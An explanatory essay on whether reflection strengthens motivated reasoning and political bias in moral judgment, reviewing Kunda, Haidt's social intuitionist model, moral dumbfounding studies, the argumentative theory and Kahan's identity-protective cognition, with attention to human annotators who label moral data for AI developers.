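# When reflection strengthens motivated reasoning and political bias in moral judgment

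## What it means for reflection to amplify bias

Reflection is effortful, conscious thinking by one person about a question, before or after a first answer. Many psychologists call it deliberation, which Hutmacher, Altenmüller and Winter (2025) define in *Cure or curse* as the investment of cognitive effort. Researchers disagree about how it affects political bias. Some hold that people favour their own side because they think too little, so more thought would bring them closer to the evidence. Others hold that reflection mainly gives people better defences of what they already favour. The dispute matters to AI developers, who collect moral judgments from annotators, people who judge examples used to train or test a system. An instruction to think carefully is an obvious addition to such a task.

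Suppose an annotator has to judge whether protesters who sat in a road and held up traffic for an hour did something wrong. She sympathises with their cause and answers within a few seconds that they did not. She then gets a minute to think before she confirms or changes her answer. She might picture the people stuck in their cars, ask herself what she would say about a protest she disliked, and change her mind. She might think for the whole minute and end up with the same view. Or she might collect reasons for her answer (the delay was short, the police had notice, the cause is urgent) and become more confident in it and readier to excuse the next protest of the same kind. Her moral label, the verdict that the developer records, is "not wrong" in both of the last two cases, so the developer cannot tell from the label whether reflection hardened her view or had no effect. A changed label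 would not prove that she had corrected a mistake either, since her quick answer may have been the better one.

There is good evidence that sympathy for a cause colours judgments of protests. In *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues showed people a video of a demonstration. Half believed the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside an abortion clinic, and the other half believed they were protesting against the US military's "don't ask, don't tell" policy outside a recruitment centre. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, participants acted as jurors and reported what they had seen. People with the same cultural outlook gave different reports depending on the supposed cause, even on whether the protesters had screamed in pedestrians' faces. The experiment varied the cause but not the thinking time, so it shows a bias but not how further reflection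 would have affected it.

### Goals in reasoning

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in the service of a goal other than accuracy, usually without the reasoner noticing. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the standard account, distinguishes two goals. A person with an accuracy goal wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, and uses the beliefs and strategies that seem most appropriate, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular conclusion and uses those that seem most likely to yield it. Kunda called both kinds of reasoning motivated, but later writers mostly keep the word for the directional kind. For instance, someone who hopes to do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures, then build a theory of why her character suits her to study, without noticing that she also knows things that would support the opposite conclusion.

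On this account, people can reach a conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and strong contrary arguments often force them to give it up. Reflection may therefore amplify bias, because someone with more skill at building justifications, or more time to build them, could keep a conclusion that someone else would have to abandon.

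Rationalization is the narrower practice of finding reasons for a conclusion reached on other grounds. The annotator who collects excuses after her quick verdict is rationalizing. According to the social intuitionist model in moral psychology, most moral reasoning is rationalization.

Kunda reviewed evidence that an accuracy goal does not reliably correct bias. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their judgments to others thought in more complex ways and, as a result, gave more weight to irrelevant information. In two studies by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people were less biased if they learned that they would have to justify their judgments before they saw the evidence, but learning this afterwards had no effect. This suggests that asking an annotator to take care may not help once they have read the case and answered.

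Hutmacher and colleagues use Kunda's distinction between accuracy goals and directional goals to reconcile the two camps. They predict that more deliberation reduces bias when accuracy goals dominate and increases it when directional goals do. They knew of no study that had manipulated or measured both the goal and the deliberation precisely enough to test this.

### Ability, thinking time and instructions

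Much of the evidence in this field concerns cognitive sophistication, a person's measured ability or disposition to reason well. The usual measures are science knowledge, numeracy (skill at understanding and using numbers) and the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, introduced the CRT as a set of three problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 pence, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. The ball costs 5 pence. A person who gets this right has probably stopped to check, but the problem also takes some arithmetic, so CRT scores partly measure numeracy.

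When people say that reflection makes bias worse, they may have any of three claims in mind:

- The ability claim: people with more cognitive sophistication are more biased.
- The thinking-time claim: making a person think longer makes that person more biased.
- The instruction claim: telling people to reflect makes their answers more biased.

The Cultural Cognition Project's *Motivated system 2 reasoning* starts from the finding that polarization over risks is greater among people with more science literacy and numeracy. It concludes that such people use "System 2" reasoning, the slow and effortful kind, when doing so helps them fit their beliefs to those of their group. This may be true, but test scores and beliefs do not show what anyone did while thinking. Numerate people also differ from others in more than effort. They may, for example, have read more about the issue or had firmer opinions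 to begin with. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that a trait score only approximates how much a person deliberates on a given task. Numeracy scores may also partly measure a wish to be accurate with numbers, and they may be a poor guide to how hard someone thinks about an argument that contains none.

Research on false news shows that claims about reflective ability may not hold for thinking time. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled 31 experiments in which 11,561 Americans judged headlines true or false. They separated discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, from response bias, the general tendency to answer "true" or "false". People tended to call a headline true when it suited their politics, and this tendency was stronger among those with higher CRT scores. In the experiment behind *Time pressure reduces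 misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people under time pressure became worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but their response bias did not change. The two results are compatible because the pooled analysis compares people with different CRT scores, while the experiment compares people given more or less time.

Instructions to reflect are no better a guide than thinking time to whether people reflected, because people may not follow them. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*, compared common techniques for making people reflect in an online experiment with 3,667 participants. They scored participants on the number of correct answers to five problems, three of them from the CRT. People told to rely on reason rather than emotion took a median of 105 seconds over the problems, against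 93 and 87 seconds in the two control groups, but did not score reliably higher. A forced wait of 20 seconds per problem raised the median to 139 seconds and also failed to raise scores. Scores did rise when the researchers paid for correct answers, asked for a written justification of each answer, or trained people on typical errors. So when an instruction to reflect leaves bias unchanged, it may have failed to improve reflection, and the null result is weak evidence about what real reflection would do.

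Isler and Yilmaz also tested the arrangement in the annotator's case, where people give a quick answer and then a considered one. Second answers were better than first answers, but no better than the answers of people who had not been rushed. The time limit had made the first answers worse, and the extra thought only reversed that effect. Comparing rushed verdicts with considered ones can therefore make reflection look more powerful than it is.

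Hutmacher and colleagues note that asking people to consider information "carefully and objectively", a common way to strengthen accuracy goals, may also make them deliberate more. If their answers then become less partisan, the cause could be the stronger accuracy goal, the extra deliberation or both.

### A test for amplification

All three claims are about the growth of a gap, and one equation can express them. Take factual questions whose correct answer is sometimes congenial, meaning that it suits the political side of the person answering, and sometimes uncongenial. Then fit the regression

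Y = b0 + b1C + b2R + b3(C×R)

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. C is 1 if the correct answer is congenial and 0 if it is not. R is the reflection variable in the claim, such as a numeracy score, or an indicator that is 1 for people who had extra time and 0 for people who did not. The coefficient b1 is the partisan gap, the difference in accuracy between congenial and uncongenial items, when R is zero. One unit of R raises accuracy by b2 on uncongenial items and by b2 + b3 on congenial ones, so the gap at any level of R is b1 + b3R. Amplification means that b3 is positive. If b3 is negative, the gap shrinks as R rises.

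In an invented example, people low in R (R = 0) get 50% of congenial items and 40% of uncongenial items right. The table gives two possible results for people high in R (R = 1), with b2 and b3 in percentage points.

| | Congenial | Uncongenial | Gap | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low R | 50% | 40% | 10 points | | |
| High R, gap grows | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 10 | 20 |
| High R, gap stays the same | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 30 | 0 |

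Where the gap grows, the high-R group is still more accurate on both kinds of item. Greater accuracy can therefore accompany greater bias, so showing that good reasoners are more often right does not refute the ability claim. Sultan and colleagues found something like this combination. People with higher CRT scores were much better at telling true headlines from false ones, but were also more biased towards congenial headlines.

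A constant gap has also been found in real data. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the motivated numeracy experiment, in which the gap had been largest among the most numerate. They asked 2,355 Americans to read a small table of data on a divisive policy such as gun control. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Accuracy rose with numeracy at almost the same rate whether the answer was congenial (a coefficient of 0.111) or uncongenial (0.110), and the estimate of b3 was 0.002. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, cite an earlier experiment with a larger gap, in which 69.3% answered correctly on one side and 50.5% on the other.

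The meaning of the coefficients depends on how the model is set up. Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, centred numeracy at zero, so their b1 is the effect of congeniality at average numeracy rather than among the least numerate. They also let C vary with the strength of a person's politics and added terms in the square of numeracy, which let the gap change along a curve. The scale matters too. In the invented example with a constant gap, the odds of a correct answer are 1.5 times as high on congenial items at low R and about 1.7 times as high at high R. A logistic regression, which uses odds, would therefore show slight amplification where the equation above shows none. Stagnaro and colleagues ran both kinds of model and reached the same conclusion with each.

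A positive b3 also does not identify the cause of the growth. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) point out in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* that experiments often confound people's political identity with their prior beliefs about the facts. A person can favour a result because it fits those beliefs, without wanting to protect a group.

Polarization is growth in the distance between the average views of opposed groups, and it can occur without any change in anyone's bias. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* describes how a population moving from one consensus to another, for example on the acceptance of homosexuality, becomes polarized for a time if one group moves faster, even though both are moving in the same direction.

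### Verdicts without an answer key

The regression above requires correct answers, as do the finer measures of bias. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* (Stolp, Finn and colleagues, 2026) measures a person's bias by comparing how well they tell true claims from false ones when the correct answers suit the left and when they suit the right. The study therefore used only claims that were clearly true or false and contained no evaluative language. It could not have included "The protest was wrong", because that claim has no agreed correct answer.

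For moral verdicts, Y must be the verdict itself, such as a rating of how acceptable the protest was from 1 to 7, and C must mark whether the protesters are on the annotator's side. The comparison should use matched pairs, two versions of a case that differ only in the group involved. If everyone judged the same protest, C would coincide with the annotator's politics, and a difference in values between left and right would be mistaken for bias. *Mind the Gap* reports a partisan gap between matched cases. Both Democrats and Republicans judged identical acts of violence more justified when the victim belonged to the other party.

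Suppose annotators answering quickly rate their own side's protest 4 and the other side's 3, and after a minute's thought they rate them 5 and 2. The gap has grown from one point to three, which is amplification. On the factual questions b2 measured improvement, but here it is −1 and shows only that annotators became harsher towards the other side's protest. We can't tell from the data whether 2 is nearer the truth than 3, because that is a moral question. For the same reason, a gap of zero shows only that annotators treat the two groups alike, and they could be treating both too harshly.

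A gap between judgments of two versions can also have an explanation other than bias if the versions differ in more than the group. In the protest video, the footage was the same for everyone, so the cause the demonstrators were said to support should not have affected whether people saw them block the door. But it could reasonably affect whether people thought blocking the door was wrong. An annotator could believe, on reflection and without favouring anyone, that keeping a patient out of a clinic is worse than keeping a recruit out of an office.

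## The view that moral reasoning defends intuitive verdicts

According to the social intuitionist model, the annotator who spends her minute collecting excuses for the protesters is reasoning about right and wrong as most people do. Haidt (2001) proposed the model in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* to challenge a tradition in psychology that treated people's stated reasons as the causes of their moral verdicts. Lawrence Kohlberg, the leading figure in that tradition, had interviewed children and adults about dilemmas and ranked each person by the quality of their reasoning.

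Haidt defines a moral intuition as a verdict that appears in the mind suddenly, with a feeling of approval or disapproval and no awareness of any steps that led to it. Moral reasoning is conscious, takes effort and proceeds in steps. Haidt holds that intuitions cause most moral verdicts and that reasoning usually comes afterwards, as rationalization. He offered this as a plausible hypothesis about how people judge. He did not think they ought to judge this way, and he noted that intuitions often lead to bad public policy.

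### The six links

Haidt describes moral judgment as six processes, which he calls links and numbers as follows.

1. The intuitive judgment link leads from an intuition to a verdict. The annotator reads about the blocked road, feels sympathy for the protesters and judges that they did nothing wrong.
2. The post hoc reasoning link leads from the verdict to a search for arguments in its favour. Her excuses for the protesters belong here.
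3. The reasoned persuasion link leads from her arguments to another person's intuitions. Haidt thinks that moral arguments rarely persuade, and that when they do, it is because the listener comes to feel differently about the case.
4. The social persuasion link leads from her verdict to other people's verdicts without any argument. People drift towards what their friends and allies think.
5. The reasoned judgment link leads from reasoning to a verdict that overrides the first intuition, by what Haidt calls "sheer force of logic".
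6. The private reflection link leads from thinking about the case to a new intuition that contradicts the first, typically because she imagines herself in someone else's place. She then follows the stronger intuition or uses a principle to choose between them.

Links 3 and 4 need a second person, and link 2 does not change the verdict, so someone reasoning alone can change a verdict only through links 5 and 6. The annotator uses link 6 if she pictures the people stuck in their cars and begins to feel for them. She uses link 5 if she asks what she would say about a protest she disliked and then holds her own side to the same rule.

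Haidt thinks that links 5 and 6 rarely operate. He expects link 5 to work mainly when the first intuition is weak and the person has mental capacity to spare, and he names philosophers as one of the few groups who reason this way. When the intuition is strong, he expects a "dual attitude", in which the person states the reasoned verdict but still has the original intuition. Link 6 operates when intuitions conflict. For example, abortion may feel wrong when a person thinks about the fetus and right when they think about the woman. Haidt thinks such a person builds a case for each side in turn until one begins to feel right.

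### Why Haidt thinks reasoning comes second

Some of Haidt's evidence comes from an earlier study with Silvia Koller and Maria Dias, which asked Americans and Brazilians about acts that were offensive but written to be harmless, such as eating one's dead pet dog. Most participants agreed that nobody had been hurt, yet they usually called the acts wrong. Their discomfort at the idea of watching the act predicted their verdicts better than their claims about harm did. Richer Philadelphians, however, mostly did not condemn acts they saw as harmless.

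A correlation of this kind can't show which came first, and Haidt makes the same point against his opponents. Elliot Turiel and colleagues found that people who believe life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion, and they thought the belief explained the opposition. Haidt replies that a gut feeling against abortion could just as well have produced the belief.

An experiment he ran with Thalia Wheatley gives better evidence of causation. They hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust on seeing a particular word, "take" for some and "often" for others. The participants then read six mildly disgusting stories, each containing one of the two words, and judged the stories with their own word more harshly. So a feeling irrelevant to the case can make a verdict harsher. But the experiment did not test whether further thought would have removed the effect.

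Haidt also argues that people are bad at identifying the reasons for their own behavior. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, people took electric shocks after swallowing a placebo that they were told caused palpitations. They tolerated four times as much shock as people without the pill, apparently because they blamed it for their symptoms. Only 25% said afterwards that they had thought about the pill. The others gave other explanations, such as having got used to shocks while building radios as a boy.

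### Lawyers and judges

Haidt compares the moral reasoner to a lawyer defending a client, who begins with a conclusion and looks for whatever supports it, rather than a judge, who is supposed to hear the evidence before reaching a verdict. The bias lies mostly in the search. When asked for evidence, people tend to look on their preferred side and often stop at the first argument that seems to make sense.

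Two kinds of motives keep the search one-sided. Relatedness motives are concerns about getting on with other people and making a good impression on them. In one experiment Haidt cites, people expected to discuss an issue with a partner whose views they knew, and they shifted their own stated views towards the partner's before the conversation began. Haidt thinks it would be strange if people had evolved a moral sense built only for accuracy, since an accurate judge would sometimes side with enemies against friends.

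Coherence motives are wishes to protect one's picture of oneself and the world. People who want to believe that the world is just may blame an innocent victim, because undeserved suffering threatens that belief. People also punish violators of their culture's values more severely after thinking about their own death. Coherence motives include political commitments too. Haidt cites the finding that students with firm views on the death penalty scrutinised studies that opposed their view much more closely than studies that supported it.

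He allows that moral reasoning can be objective, but only when people have time and mental capacity, want to be accurate, have no earlier verdict to defend, and are not influenced by either family of motives. An annotator working alone may feel little pressure to please anyone. But if she is judging a protest for a cause she supports, coherence motives are likely to be active, and if the task asks for a quick answer before the considered one, she also has an earlier verdict to defend.

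### Moral dumbfounding

The best-known evidence for the model comes from interviews with about 30 students at the University of Virginia, which Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) describe in *Moral dumbfounding*, a departmental report from Lund University. The researchers expected students to reason calmly about one story, Kohlberg's dilemma about Heinz, a man who considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife. Two others were meant to provoke a strong intuition that is hard to justify. In one, an adult brother and sister on holiday sleep together once, using two forms of contraception. They enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The other was about cannibalism. The researchers also asked students to drink juice into which someone had dipped a sterilised cockroach and to sign over their souls to the experimenter, as Astuti and Bloch (2015) recount in *The causal cognition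 of wrong doing*.

The interviewer played devil's advocate against whatever reasons the students gave. When students who condemned the siblings mentioned inbreeding, he reminded them of the contraception. When they mentioned emotional damage, he pointed out that the story excluded it. They tried and dropped other arguments, with nervous laughter and growing frustration, and many finally said they knew the behaviour was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt and his colleagues called this state moral dumbfounding, and the Heinz dilemma did not produce it. The share of students who said the siblings' behaviour was OK rose only from 20% at the start to 32% by the end.

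The argument is that if the students' reasons had produced the verdict, they would have given up the verdict when they gave up the reasons. Because the verdict remained, something else must have caused it, which Haidt takes to be a flash of revulsion. The students who did change their minds also fit the model, since they were responding to another person's arguments (link 3).

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, object that the students still had reasons, because readers need not believe a story's stipulation that nobody came to harm. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable parts of the incest story were, from 0 to 100. These undergraduates readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (a mean of 83). They did not believe that the relationship would be unaffected (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or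 those close to them (20).

Their second study repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the siblings. The interviewer told 19 of these that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of them changed their verdict, but most dropped the reasons they had given, and across the study 15 chose an option saying they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. By the usual signs, they were dumbfounded. Yet all 21 then said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer asked 17 of them about this mismatch, most said they had felt pressed to drop their reasons or had assumed they had to answer as if no harm were possible.

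In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason left for their verdict. Of 53 students, 14 believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 still said the act was not OK. In interviews, one said he had only been reporting the social norm, another withdrew her verdict, and a third kept the verdict but gave up the principle. The fourth kept both and could not reconcile them, so Royzman and colleagues put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53.

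The figure makes dumbfounding look rarer than the evidence warrants. Most of the 53 could not have counted as dumbfounded, because they either had not condemned the act or had a reason for condemning it. Of the three who condemned it against their own stated beliefs, one was dumbfounded and another dropped a principle to keep a verdict, which fits Haidt's comparison of moral reasoning to a lawyer defending a client. Three people are too few to support any rate.

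The students' belief that the siblings' relationship would suffer may itself have been a product of post hoc reasoning. Students who held this belief were much more likely to condemn the siblings, and it predicted condemnation better than disgust did. But the students had given their verdicts four weeks before they reported the belief, and Royzman and colleagues accept that people may infer harm from wrongness and that some of their participants may have done so. Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) also doubt that people see sibling incest as harmless. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, they give perceived harm a larger role, arguing that it underlies even verdicts that people express in the language of purity. Royzman's studies show that an interview can make people look as though they have no reasons when they have several, but they don't establish whether those reasons caused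 the verdict.

Cillian McHugh and colleagues have since found dumbfounding in larger samples, at lower rates than the first study suggested. They also contest Royzman's criteria for deciding that someone has a reason. They estimate that those criteria wrongly excluded people from the dumbfounded group half the time, compared with less than 10% for their own. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the method beyond the West, to students in China, graduates in India and a mixed group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Participants judged up to four stories, read three counterarguments to each, and then chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong, it was wrong and they could give a reason, or it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Only the last answer counted as dumbfounding.

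| Sample | Participants | Dumbfounded at least once in four stories | Range across stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 42 | 50% | 17–31% |
| India | 181 | 49% | 11–26% |
| Mainly Middle East and North Africa | 253 | 39% | 9–19% |

A further 123 Chinese participants judged only the cannibalism story, and 38% were dumbfounded. The effect is therefore not limited to American undergraduates, though all three samples were educated people with links to universities. The results for individual stories fit the original study less well. The Heinz dilemma, which was supposed to invite calm reasoning, left between 11% and 19% of people dumbfounded, and in India the highest rate came from a story about pushing a man off a bridge to save five others from a runaway trolley. Immediate disgust does not obviously explain either result. McHugh and colleagues suggest instead that people learn to sort acts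 into right and wrong through practice, often without discussing why, and that they struggle when asked for reasons.

Astuti and Bloch offer another explanation, based on fieldwork in Madagascar. People there also cannot say why incest is wrong, but they are troubled by the thought of a society that permits it. A student asked about two particular siblings may likewise be thinking about family life in general, and may feel that a personal opinion is irrelevant. Astuti and Bloch did not test this explanation on students.

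Dumbfounding is less informative about political verdicts than its fame suggests. If McHugh and colleagues are right, people run out of reasons for condemning incest partly because they seldom discuss it. Partisans, however, constantly hear arguments about abortion, policing and protest. An annotator defending her side's protest would therefore probably have plenty to say, but that would not show that the arguments had led her to the verdict.

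### The argumentative theory

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011) and their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain why reasoning would be one-sided. On their argumentative theory, reasoning evolved to help people persuade others and judge the arguments others put to them. Someone trying to persuade does best to look for points in her own favour, while her listener needs to tell good arguments from bad ones, so as to learn from the good and resist the bad. The theory therefore predicts that people will be biased and rather lazy when they produce arguments, and more exacting when they assess other people's.

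In a discussion the bias does limited damage, because each side makes its own case and tests the other's. Mercier and Sperber point to logic puzzles that most people get wrong on their own but that groups solve much more often after talking them over. The theory predicts that a person thinking alone will find mostly reasons for what she already believes, accept weak ones because nobody challenges them, and end up more confident or more extreme. If she has no opinion yet, or feels pulled both ways, the bias has less to support, and thinking alone may help her.

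Mercier and Sperber think lone reasoning can do harm, whereas Haidt thinks it usually has little effect. They are also more hopeful than he is about argument between people who disagree, which he describes as mostly bitter and futile. Haidt expects that when two people start with strong, opposing intuitions, the reasoning each provokes in the other may push them further apart. This prediction is about arguments between people, so it does not apply to an annotator working alone.

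### From an unchanged verdict to a more biased one

Post hoc reasoning alone does not make bias worse. Suppose the annotator rates her own side's protest 5 on the seven-point scale of acceptability and an identical protest by the other side 3. She thinks for a minute, finds reasons for both ratings and keeps them. The gap is still two points, so b3, the coefficient that measures amplification, is zero. If reasoning only ever defends the first verdict, telling people to reflect neither reduces nor increases their bias.

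Amplification requires a further premise. One candidate is Mercier and Sperber's prediction that reasons accumulate and push the verdict further in the direction it already leans. Research on the mere thought effect, in which attitudes become more extreme after a period of thinking, gives this prediction some support. The 5 might then become a 6 and the 3 a 2, doubling the gap to four points. But the gap grows only because the two ratings lie on opposite sides of the midpoint. If the annotator had disapproved of both protests and rated them 3 and 2, the same push would give 2 and 1, and the gap would still be one point.

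Perhaps reasons raise only her confidence. Her ratings would then stay the same, and so would the gap.

A different premise is that people reason to defend their side, even against their own first intuition. Suppose the annotator's gut reaction is that both protests were wrong, and she rates each 3. Uncomfortable about condemning her allies, she looks for excuses only for them and raises their rating to 5. Reflection has now created a gap between the ratings. This reasoning is not post hoc in Haidt's sense, since it changed the verdict, but the coherence motives he describes could easily prompt it. The premise that reasoning defends intuitions and the premise that it defends one's side therefore lead to different predictions whenever a person's first reaction goes against her politics.

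McHugh and colleagues collected ratings that bear on the first of these premises. Participants rated each act, and their confidence in that rating, before and after the counterarguments. In India, the mean rating for cannibalism was 2.1 out of 7 both times, and mean confidence went from 5.6 to 5.7. Across all the samples and stories, mean confidence changed by no more than 0.3 points. The only verdict that changed significantly was on a man who breaks a promise to his dying mother, and it became more lenient, going from 3.9 to 4.4. People mostly kept their verdicts, as Haidt would expect, and did not on average become harsher.

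This is only a rough test. The participants were reading arguments against their verdicts, which may have offset a tendency to become more extreme, and there was no comparison group that thought about the stories without reading arguments. The stories also did not pit one political side against another.

### When private reasoning changes a verdict

Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, argues that Haidt underrates private reasoning. Her evidence comes largely from research on stereotypes and first impressions, which Haidt had used to illustrate link 1. In one experiment, researchers exposed people to words for good or bad personality traits, then asked for their impression of someone in a supposedly unrelated task. Their impressions shifted towards the traits unless they had been motivated to be accurate. This motive did not prevent the shift in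 participants who also had to rehearse a string of digits, which took up their attention. Since automatic processes do not need attention, Fine concludes that conscious effort had intervened between the intuition and the judgment.

She adds that earlier reasoning may shape a quick verdict. Margo Monteith and Corrine Voils asked people low in prejudice to rate racist jokes, sometimes while distracted. Those who admitted that their reactions fell short of their principles liked the jokes more when distracted. Those who reported no such conflict disliked the jokes equally in both conditions, as if their principles had become habits. If so, an annotator's fast answer might reflect years of careful thought about protest.

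Fine's third point is that the wish to be accurate also motivates people. In an experiment by Jennifer Lerner and colleagues, anger from watching a film of a teenager being beaten led people to judge defendants in unrelated negligence cases more harshly. Those who expected to explain their judgments to a researcher overcame this effect.

Fine shows that private reasoning can correct an intuition, but she calls how often it does so an open question. She also has to extrapolate, because most of the experiments asked for impressions of people rather than verdicts on acts. One of her examples suggests that people correct only the biases they disapprove of. Participants who thought it unacceptable to stereotype African Americans tried hard to avoid it, but they freely stereotyped skinheads, which they had no strong objection to doing. This limit matters for politics because many partisans may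 feel no more guilt about thinking badly of the other party than those participants felt about stereotyping skinheads. If so, they would never begin the effort Fine describes.

In the first experiment in Paxton, Ungar and Greene's *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), some participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test before judging a set of moral dilemmas. Taking the test first led to more utilitarian verdicts, which favour the act with the best overall outcome even if it harms someone. The increase came from participants who had been more reflective on the test. This suggests that reflection can shift a verdict, though a utilitarian verdict is not necessarily less biased.

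The second experiment returned to incest between consenting adult siblings and varied the quality of an argument defending the siblings and the time participants had to think about it. The strong argument was that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because inbreeding causes birth defects, so the disgust is no guide when contraception has removed that danger. The weak argument was that if the siblings make love, there is more love in the world. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one when participants had to wait two minutes before answering, but not when they answered immediately.

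Haidt expected reasoning to override an intuition mainly when the intuition is weak, and few intuitions are stronger than the one against incest. If people had used the two minutes of reflection only to defend their first reaction, the quality of the argument should have made no difference. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that extra thought always strengthens the first verdict.

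But the researchers supplied the argument, so participants spent the time assessing what someone else had said, which Mercier and Sperber think people do well. No group had the same two minutes without an argument to consider. An annotator whom a developer tells to think carefully is usually given no argument either, and has only the ones that occur to her.

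## The view that skilled reasoners protect their group's beliefs

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has built a theory on the premise that people reason to defend their side's beliefs about factual questions, such as whether human activity is warming the planet or whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. The theory predicts that the best reasoners will be the most partisan, and much of the case for this claim rests on his experiments.

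### Why a wrong belief can pay

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) calls the theory the identity-protective cognition thesis. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning that aims to keep beliefs that mark membership of one's group. The argument for the thesis is that a person can have more to lose by disagreeing with her group than by being wrong. An ordinary person who is wrong about climate change suffers almost no harm from the error, because nothing she does as a consumer or voter will alter the climate or the government's policy. But if she disagrees with the people around her, she may lose their trust and even her chances of work.

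*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who tells his coworkers that he is anxious about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who tells her colleagues that the scientific consensus is a hoax. Both can expect people to avoid them, so each would be better off sharing their colleagues' view, even though only one of the two groups can be right.

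In this sense a false belief can be rational for the person who holds it. But Kahan and his colleagues do not think the outcome is good, because if everybody forms beliefs this way, the public is slow to agree on facts it needs to protect itself. No individual can solve this problem by changing her own mind.

The thesis applies only to the few questions on which a person's position has come to signal loyalty to their group. Americans do not split along political lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, and on questions like that Kahan expects better reasoners to have more accurate beliefs.

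People don't need reasoning skill to learn what their friends believe, but it helps them explain away evidence against those beliefs. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, adds that careful readers are more likely to notice when evidence reflects on their group. Careless readers may miss the threat and so have no reason to resist the evidence.

A false belief can harm a person more than breaking with their group would, contrary to what Kahan's thesis assumes. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (Glüer-Pagin and Spectre 2024) mentions scepticism about covid vaccines, which became a sign of membership in some conservative American groups even though refusing the vaccine could be fatal. Some people evidently keep such beliefs even when being wrong could seriously harm them. Kahan's participants also answered online surveys that their friends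 and coworkers would never see, so a partisan answer did nothing for their reputations. The same is true of annotators whose labels are anonymous. The thesis therefore has to assume that people protect their standing by unconscious habit, even when nobody will find out.

Kahan applies the thesis to facts because he doesn't find disagreement about values puzzling. Liberals and conservatives weigh wealth against equality differently, and explaining this doesn't require a theory of biased reasoning. But the same argument about personal consequences would apply to moral verdicts. People can infer something about whose side the annotator is on from whether she excuses the protesters in the road, and a mistaken verdict harms her personally no more than a mistaken belief about the climate does.

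### The rival explanation and an earlier finding

Kahan's opponents think the public is divided over climate change and guns because it understands science poorly, a view he calls the science comprehension thesis. On this view, most people know little science and judge risks by System 1, quick, intuitive thinking that exaggerates vivid dangers such as terrorism and underrates remote ones. It isn't obvious why this would divide people by party. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre suggest that people who cannot interpret the evidence fall back on what they already strongly believe. If so, the partisan gap should shrink as skill rises (a negative b3), whereas Kahan predicts it will grow.

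Kahan was not the first to find more bias among people better equipped to defend their views. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, ran two experiments on how people evaluate arguments about affirmative action and gun control. Participants rated arguments they agreed with as stronger than arguments they disagreed with. Their attitudes also became more extreme, especially if they had begun with strong views or knew a lot about politics. Taber and Lodge had expected this of politically knowledgeable people, who have more "ammunition" against unwelcome facts. But political knowledge is different from reasoning skill, and Kahan's studies instead measured science literacy, numeracy and CRT scores.

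### Climate risk

In the 2012 study, Kahan and colleagues asked 1,540 American adults how much risk climate change poses to human health, safety or prosperity, on a scale from 0 to 10. They tested science literacy with questions such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and numeracy with 14 word problems.

Kahan and his colleagues sorted people by cultural outlook rather than by party. Hierarchical individualists respect social rank and dislike collective interference with people in authority. Kahan expects them to play down environmental dangers because accepting the dangers would justify restrictions on industry. Egalitarian communitarians favour equality and collective provision, and are already suspicious of industry. On average, hierarchical individualists rated the risk of climate change at 3.15, and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4.

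In the whole sample, concern fell slightly as science literacy (r = −0.05) and numeracy (r = −0.09) rose. If poor understanding of science kept people from worrying, concern should have risen with both.

Concern rose with the combined score for science literacy and numeracy among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) but fell among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap between the two cultural groups was therefore greatest among people with the highest scores. The gap in their ratings of the risk from nuclear power also widened as scores rose.

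These correlations are small. With a correlation of −0.12, the combined score accounts for less than 2% of the variation in hierarchical individualists' ratings, whereas the average ratings of the two groups differ by more than four points. Most of the disagreement existed at every level of skill. The result still counts against the science comprehension thesis, which predicts that the groups converge as skill increases.

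A survey of beliefs is weaker evidence for identity protection because it cannot show how people reached those beliefs. Kahan and colleagues presented their account as provisional and in need of experimental support.

### Judging a test of open-mindedness

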